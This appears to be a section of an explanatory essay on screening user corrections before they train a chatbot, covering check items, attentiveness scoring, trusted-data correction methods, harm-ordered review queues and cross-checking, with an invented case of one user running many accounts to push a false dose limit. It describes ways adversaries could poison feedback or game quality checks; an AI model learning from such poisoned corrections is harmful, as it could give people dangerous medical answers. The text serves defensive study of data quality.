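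### Check items with known answers

Organisers of paid annotation often include questions whose answers they already know. Ju and colleagues did this when crowdworkers judged the BlenderBot 3 messages. Each assignment contained one conversation with a known answer, and the researchers discarded all the work of anyone who got it wrong.

A score based on a few check items is very rough. If a user is right with probability *p* and answers *n* items, the standard error of the score is

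√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a user who is right 80% of the time, the standard error of measured accuracy is about 13 percentage points after ten check items and 4 points after a hundred. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of check items should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. Under this rule, a worker would face ten checks for 100 labels and a hundred checks for 10,000, but few chatbot users rate even a hundred answers.

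Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that check items should have clear answers and look like the rest of the work. To find clear items, they used a reward model to select the pairs of answers it was most certain about. In most of six datasets, the answer the model preferred matched the human label more than 90% of the time on the most certain tenth of pairs. They then tested 90 paid annotators with either these hidden checks or obvious ones, which contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". The hidden checks better distinguished annotators who were accurate on the remaining questions from those who were not.

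This selection method could backfire when a fact has changed. A reward model trained while the dose limit was 40 mg may assign a very high probability to "40 mg" being a better answer than "30 mg", and that pair could become a check item that Ruth fails. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that experts review the list before anyone uses it, but those experts would need this month's sources.

Annotators can also adapt to the checks. If a bonus depends on passing, annotators do best by working just hard enough to pass, and chance decides many results close to the pass mark. In the model by Liu, Cai and colleagues, the variance of the result therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks. Increasing the checks from 10 to 1,000 reduces the variance by a factor of about 17, whereas it would shrink exponentially if annotators ignored the incentive.

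When the pool of check items is small, items repeat and workers can learn to recognise them. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, built a browser plug-in that let workers share what they had seen and spot the likely checks. Workers who used it spent more time on the flagged items but did not neglect the others, so the quality of their work rose. A troll would have more reason to answer the checks correctly and lie elsewhere, and *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) warns that people who run many fake accounts may do this.

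Another option is to check whether people agree with their own earlier answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes checking by experts as the industry's usual method and proposes self-agreement as a more efficient one. It should catch people who click at random, but it would miss Karl, who would say 60 mg both times.

### Checks for ordinary users

A company can't assign questions to people who come to a chatbot with their own. It could plant errors and see who objects, but nobody should do that with dose limits. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a substitute for cases where the chatbot shows two answers and asks which is better. One answer comes from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one, so attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer more often than people who click at random:

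probability of choosing the stronger model = 1/2 + attentiveness × (μ − 1/2)

Attentiveness runs from 0 (random clicking) to 1 (full attention), and μ is how often fully attentive users would prefer the stronger model. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model in 74% of comparisons and a random clicker in 50%. After 50 comparisons, the standard errors of these rates are 6 and 7 percentage points, small enough to tell most fully attentive users from random clickers.

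A user's choices alone don't determine both the user's attentiveness and μ. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with a μ of 0.6 or barely attentive with a μ of 1. Cai and Li suggest that experts judge a few tens of comparisons to estimate μ. That estimate would then help score every user, as long as the stronger model's advantage is about the same on everyone's questions.

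Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 comparisons each and trained a language model on the choices of the 80% who seemed most attentive. In one setting, its answers beat the untrained model's 64% of the time, compared with 58% when it was trained on everyone's choices. The figure was 67% with perfect knowledge of who was attentive. When both answers came from the same model, filtering users made no difference.

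The formula does not account for users who deliberately pick the worse answer, although a negative attentiveness value could represent them. It also measures how carefully users answer rather than how much they know.

### A small trusted set for a large untrusted one

Trusted annotators can label examples without scoring anybody. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, showed what a learner can do with a few such examples in a setting they call the semi-verified model. The learner has a large dataset in which only a fraction α of the points are genuine. The rest can be anything, including points an adversary chose carefully. It also has a small number of verified points, drawn from the same source as the genuine ones.

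The learner first uses the untrusted data to produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. The list can be short because false points that resemble the genuine ones can't move the answer far. False points that do move it far must differ noticeably from the genuine ones, so the learner can separate them into their own cluster. The learner then uses the verified points to choose between the candidates, and the number of verified points it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. In the table of Ruth's, Omar's, Karl's and Lena's judgments, there were two candidates, and one verdict was enough to choose between them.

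Surprisingly, this works even if most of the data are false. When the aim is to estimate an average, the error is at most on the order of

σ / √α

where σ measures the spread of the genuine data, and the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. If the genuine share falls from 40% to 10%, the bound only doubles. But *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms produced lists of low accuracy. Verified points that merely choose from such a list leave the learner with the error of its best candidate.

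*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) applies similar ideas to people who rate items. Most of the raters may be unreliable, and they may collude, knowing fully how the reliable ones behave. The organiser can still find a set of items almost as good as the true best ones by judging a small number of items personally. In the proof, raters are reliable if their judgments match the organiser's on average and their errors are independent. An organiser who relied on last year's leaflet would therefore count Ruth as unreliable whenever she reported a change.

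Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, turned a small trusted set into a practical training method, gold loss correction:

1. Train a classifier on the untrusted labels, errors included.
2. Run it on the trusted examples. For each true label, average the probabilities that it gives to every label. The averages form a table of how often people report each label when another is true.
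3. Train a second classifier to predict the true labels. On untrusted examples, use the table to convert its predictions into the labels people would probably report, and compare those with what they did report. On trusted examples, compare the predictions directly.

The table below gives the error in classifying film reviews as positive or negative when the untrusted labels were reversed at random. Each figure is an average over corruption levels from 0% to 100% of those labels.

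| Share of labels that are trusted | Trusted labels only | All labels, no correction | Gold loss correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45.4% | 50.2% | 24.9% |
| 10% | 35.2% | 49.9% | 23.5% |
| 25% | 26.1% | 48.7% | 21.7% |

When 5% of the labels were trusted, fewer than 400 checked reviews halved the error, partly by revealing when most of the labels were reversed, which the untrusted labels alone can't show. When 25% were trusted, the untrusted labels added much less.

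The correction assumes that errors depend on the true label and not on the particular example. If users' verdicts are usually right on the trusted set, the method treats Karl's verdicts as equally reliable, even on a medicine that only he has written about.

### Later work on preference data

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of equal error rates. It estimates two rates for each answer: the chance that a user rejects it if it is good, and the chance that a user approves of it if it is bad. It then uses these rates to correct the ratings so that the errors cancel on average, much as Sumyk and Kosovan did with a single pair of rates for their automated judge. To estimate the rates, it compares the corrected ratings with trusted ratings of similar answers.

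The researchers kept 5% of three rating datasets as trusted and corrupted the rest, making some answers more likely than others to get a false rating. They then trained reward models and measured R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average rating.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
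| Gold loss correction | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Best method without trusted ratings | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Best earlier method with trusted ratings | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

CleanRM did best on all three, but the best method without trusted ratings came close, so trusted annotators added only a little against scattered errors of this kind. Pan and colleagues did not test a campaign around one false claim, where trusted annotators might matter more.

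The correction also works only if people are more likely to approve each answer when it is good than when it is bad. In the first weeks after a limit changes, nearly everyone may reject "30 mg" whether or not it is true. The two error rates for that answer then add up to 1 and the correction divides by zero, so somebody has to look up the limit.

### Review before a shared update

Trusted annotators have the most control if nothing enters a shared update until they approve it. Suppose users send 10,000 corrections a day about 600 distinct claims, and annotators can judge 200 claims a day. If they picked 200 messages at random, they would review only 2% of the total and see the most common complaints repeatedly. If the system first groups the messages by claim, each judgment covers about 17 messages on average, and the annotators can judge a third of the claims.

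Ruth's and Karl's messages belong in the same group because both are about what the limit is. A reviewer who checks the regulator's notice once can accept Ruth's figure and reject Karl's.

The reviewers still have to choose which 200 claims to judge. Going by the number of messages would let Karl push his claim up the queue with extra accounts. A better measure is the harm that waiting is likely to do each day:

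chance that the correction is true × people who ask per day × harm of one outdated answer

The table applies this to four invented cases. The unit of harm is one person taking too much because of an old limit.

| Proposed correction | Messages | People asking per day | Chance it is true | Harm per outdated answer | Expected harm per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common medicine's limit is now 30 mg | 4 | 1,000 | 50% | 1 | 500 |
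| A film came out a year earlier | 900 | 5,000 | 60% | 0.01 | 30 |
| The common medicine's limit is now 60 mg | 40 | 1,000 | 5% | 0.2 | 10 |
| A rare medicine's limit has been halved | 1 | 10 | 30% | 1 | 3 |

Ruth's claim comes first even though only four messages support it, and Karl's forty accounts gain him very little. The rare medicine comes last, below the film, because only ten people ask about it. Annotators might never reach it, so the chatbot should at least warn those people that the limit is in dispute.

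Disagreement between users is another reason to look something up. Huang and colleagues used disagreement to decide how strongly a model should learn from a comparison. Their measure of consensus is 1 when five equally reliable annotators agree, 0.28 when they split four to one, and 0.03 when they split three to two. A further step keeps even the most disputed comparison at half weight or more. Learning less from disputed comparisons suits matters of taste, but a new dose limit will be in dispute just when it most needs attention. A system would get more out of the disagreement by sending such claims to reviewers than by merely learning less from them.

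Reviewers should also judge some claims picked at random, because the urgent ones aren't typical. At 20 a day, they would judge 600 in a month, enough to estimate the share of disputed claims in which the user is right to within about 2 percentage points. The companies' accounts leave out a figure similar to this share.

Trolls could still waste reviewers' time. Four hundred invented warnings about dangerous doses would fill the queue for two days. Requiring a link to a source would at least make each false claim quicker to reject.

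Reviewing only the doubtful cases doesn't necessarily save much work either, as Qi and colleagues found with their own project's records.

### Users who check each other

Users can do some of the checking themselves. *Did I Say Something Wrong?* (Chkroun and Azaria, 2018) introduces Safebot, a chatbot that learned replies from its users and dropped a reply when other users objected to it. Safebot stored the rejected replies and did not learn new ones that resembled them.

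Four people tested the system in turn. The first taught it 15 harmless replies. The second, playing a malicious user, taught it 52 more, most of them offensive. When the system gave some of these to the third person, she scolded it ("Watch your language"), and it removed them. The fourth tried to teach it two offensive replies, and it refused one. The test was small, so it shows only that the mechanism can work.

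The obvious way to attack Safebot is to object to everything, which could make it forget what it has learned. Chkroun and Azaria partly defended against this by labelling a user malicious only after objections to at least three of that user's replies. This protects the user's reputation better than it protects the replies.

The system can also choose who does the checking. Liu and Mazumder (2021) proposed that a chatbot cross-check what one user teaches it with other users. If it picks them at random from a million accounts, and Karl owns a hundred, the chance that at least one of three checkers is Karl is about 0.03%. He can no longer get a correction accepted just because nobody else is interested in the subject. But most random users could only guess at a dose limit, so cross-checking works better for things that many people can see for themselves, such as whether a shop has closed.

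Wikipedia has policed itself in a similar way for years. Chkroun and Azaria write that bots detect and undo some vandalism, but registered editors do most of the policing by watching pages they have written or care about. Ju and colleagues suggest that committed chatbot users might settle disputes about trolls in the same way, though they did not try it.

The comparison with Wikipedia holds only if users can see what the chatbot has learned. Wikipedia editors can watch a page and see each change to it, but nobody can look at a model's weights and notice that it has learned a new dose limit. A company could publish a list of proposed factual changes, leaving out the conversations they came from. Pharmacists could then watch the entries on medicines, and an error would be easy to undo before the model was trained on it.

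### A model in the annotator's place

Researchers already use language models in place of trusted annotators. One of the methods compared in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) needed a trusted set of 256 preference pairs for one task and 512 for another. Three language models judged each pair, and the researchers reversed the label when all three disagreed with it. If these models' errors are as correlated as those Kohli measured, the three judges are equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes. If all three learned the old dose limit, their agreement on it is very weak evidence that it is correct.

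A model that can search the regulator's website is a more promising checker because it doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. In the 2026 experiments in *Reclaim Evaluation* and by Basta and colleagues, models mostly responded well to corrections they could check against evidence. This is encouraging, but in both cases the researchers supplied the evidence. A deployed checker would have to find the current notice, confirm that it came from the regulator, and match it to the right medicine and age group. If it succeeded at each step 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete all three about 86% of the time.

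Suppose a checker confirms 90% of true corrections and 1% of false ones. Its confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 90, so it raises belief in a claim from 10% to 91%. That might be enough to accept Ruth's lower limit but not Karl's higher one, for which the developers wanted 99%. Running the same checker again would add little, since it would probably find and misread the same page. A sensible division of labour would have the model attach the evidence it finds to each claim and people decide the dangerous cases.

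### What researchers have tested

Most of these schemes have never been tested with real users of a deployed model. The table shows where the feedback in each test came from and which system learned from it.

| Scheme | Source of the feedback | What learned from it |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers check complaints (Xu and colleagues) | Real users of BlenderBot 3 | The chatbot's next version |
| Hidden check items (Liu, Cai and colleagues) | 90 paid annotators | Nothing |
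| Stronger and weaker model (Cai and Li) | 400 simulated users | A language model |
| Gold loss correction (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Artificially corrupted labels | Small classifiers |
| Error rates for each answer (Pan and colleagues) | Artificially corrupted ratings | Reward models, then language models |
| Objections from other users (Chkroun and Azaria) | Four people, three with assigned roles | A simple chatbot |

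The BlenderBot 3 crowdworkers judged whether replies were good in general, which is easier than finding out whether a limit has changed. Ordering the queue by expected harm, cross-checking with random users, and having committed users settle disputes are only proposals.

### Errors, abuse and the choice of annotators

Some developers have doubted that careful checking is worth the effort. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who did little to filter their crowdworkers' labels. They hoped that collecting a large and varied set would be as good a use of resources as collecting a smaller one and checking it more. This is reasonable for learning what people generally find helpful, since every rater knows something about that, but variety is much less useful when only a few pharmacists have heard about a new limit.

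Trusted annotators also make mistakes. If an annotator is right 95% of the time and errs at random, a user who is right 90% of the time will seem to be right 86% of the time, and one who is right 25% of the time will seem to be right 27.5% of the time. The scores move towards 50%, but the order of the users stays the same. Errors that follow a pattern, such as those of an annotator who relies on an outdated leaflet, are worse. The system should therefore record the source and date of each verdict, and reopen the verdict when someone presents a newer source.

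Expertise in one subject often doesn't carry over to another. Ruth is a good source on medicines but may be a poor one on films. Giving each user a separate score for each subject would reflect this, but a hundred checks spread over ten subjects leave only ten for each, which raises the standard error from 4 points to 13. A compromise is to start from a user's overall score and adjust it for each subject only as evidence about that subject builds up, but the system would then be slow to detect that Karl is unreliable on just one medicine.

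A user can also earn trust in order to abuse it, as in the earlier example of Karl's 49 true answers and one lie. The best protection is to limit what a good record can achieve. For example, it could move a user's claims up the review queue, but reviewers would still check any claim that could hurt people. They would then see Karl's lie sooner and reject it.

Filters can exclude honest people who differ from the rest. One of the two rules Lockhart and colleagues describe accepts feedback only from users with above-average trust scores, so it always excludes somebody, even in a team where everyone is reliable. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed highly inconsistent annotators from ratings of harmfulness, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that inconsistent answers often don't express real preferences,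 in which case the filter improved the data. But those answers leaned in a particular direction, so whoever sets the threshold also influences what the model learns to treat as harmful.

When a correction is about a fact, the system can avoid some of this by judging the claim instead of the person. If Ruth's report leads a reviewer to the regulator's notice, it doesn't matter that most people disagreed with her. For matters of taste and value, reviewers have no comparable source to check.

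A company that uses trusted annotators still has to choose them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes between treating annotators as an extension of the designers, as a source of evidence, and as people with the authority to decide. Bai and colleagues used annotators in the second way, since they let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves and chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations. For questions about dose limits, annotators should also serve as a source of evidence, and a company can choose them by their record on claims that anyone can look up. For questions about what counts as harmful, there may be no such record, and the company's choice of annotators partly determines the answer.
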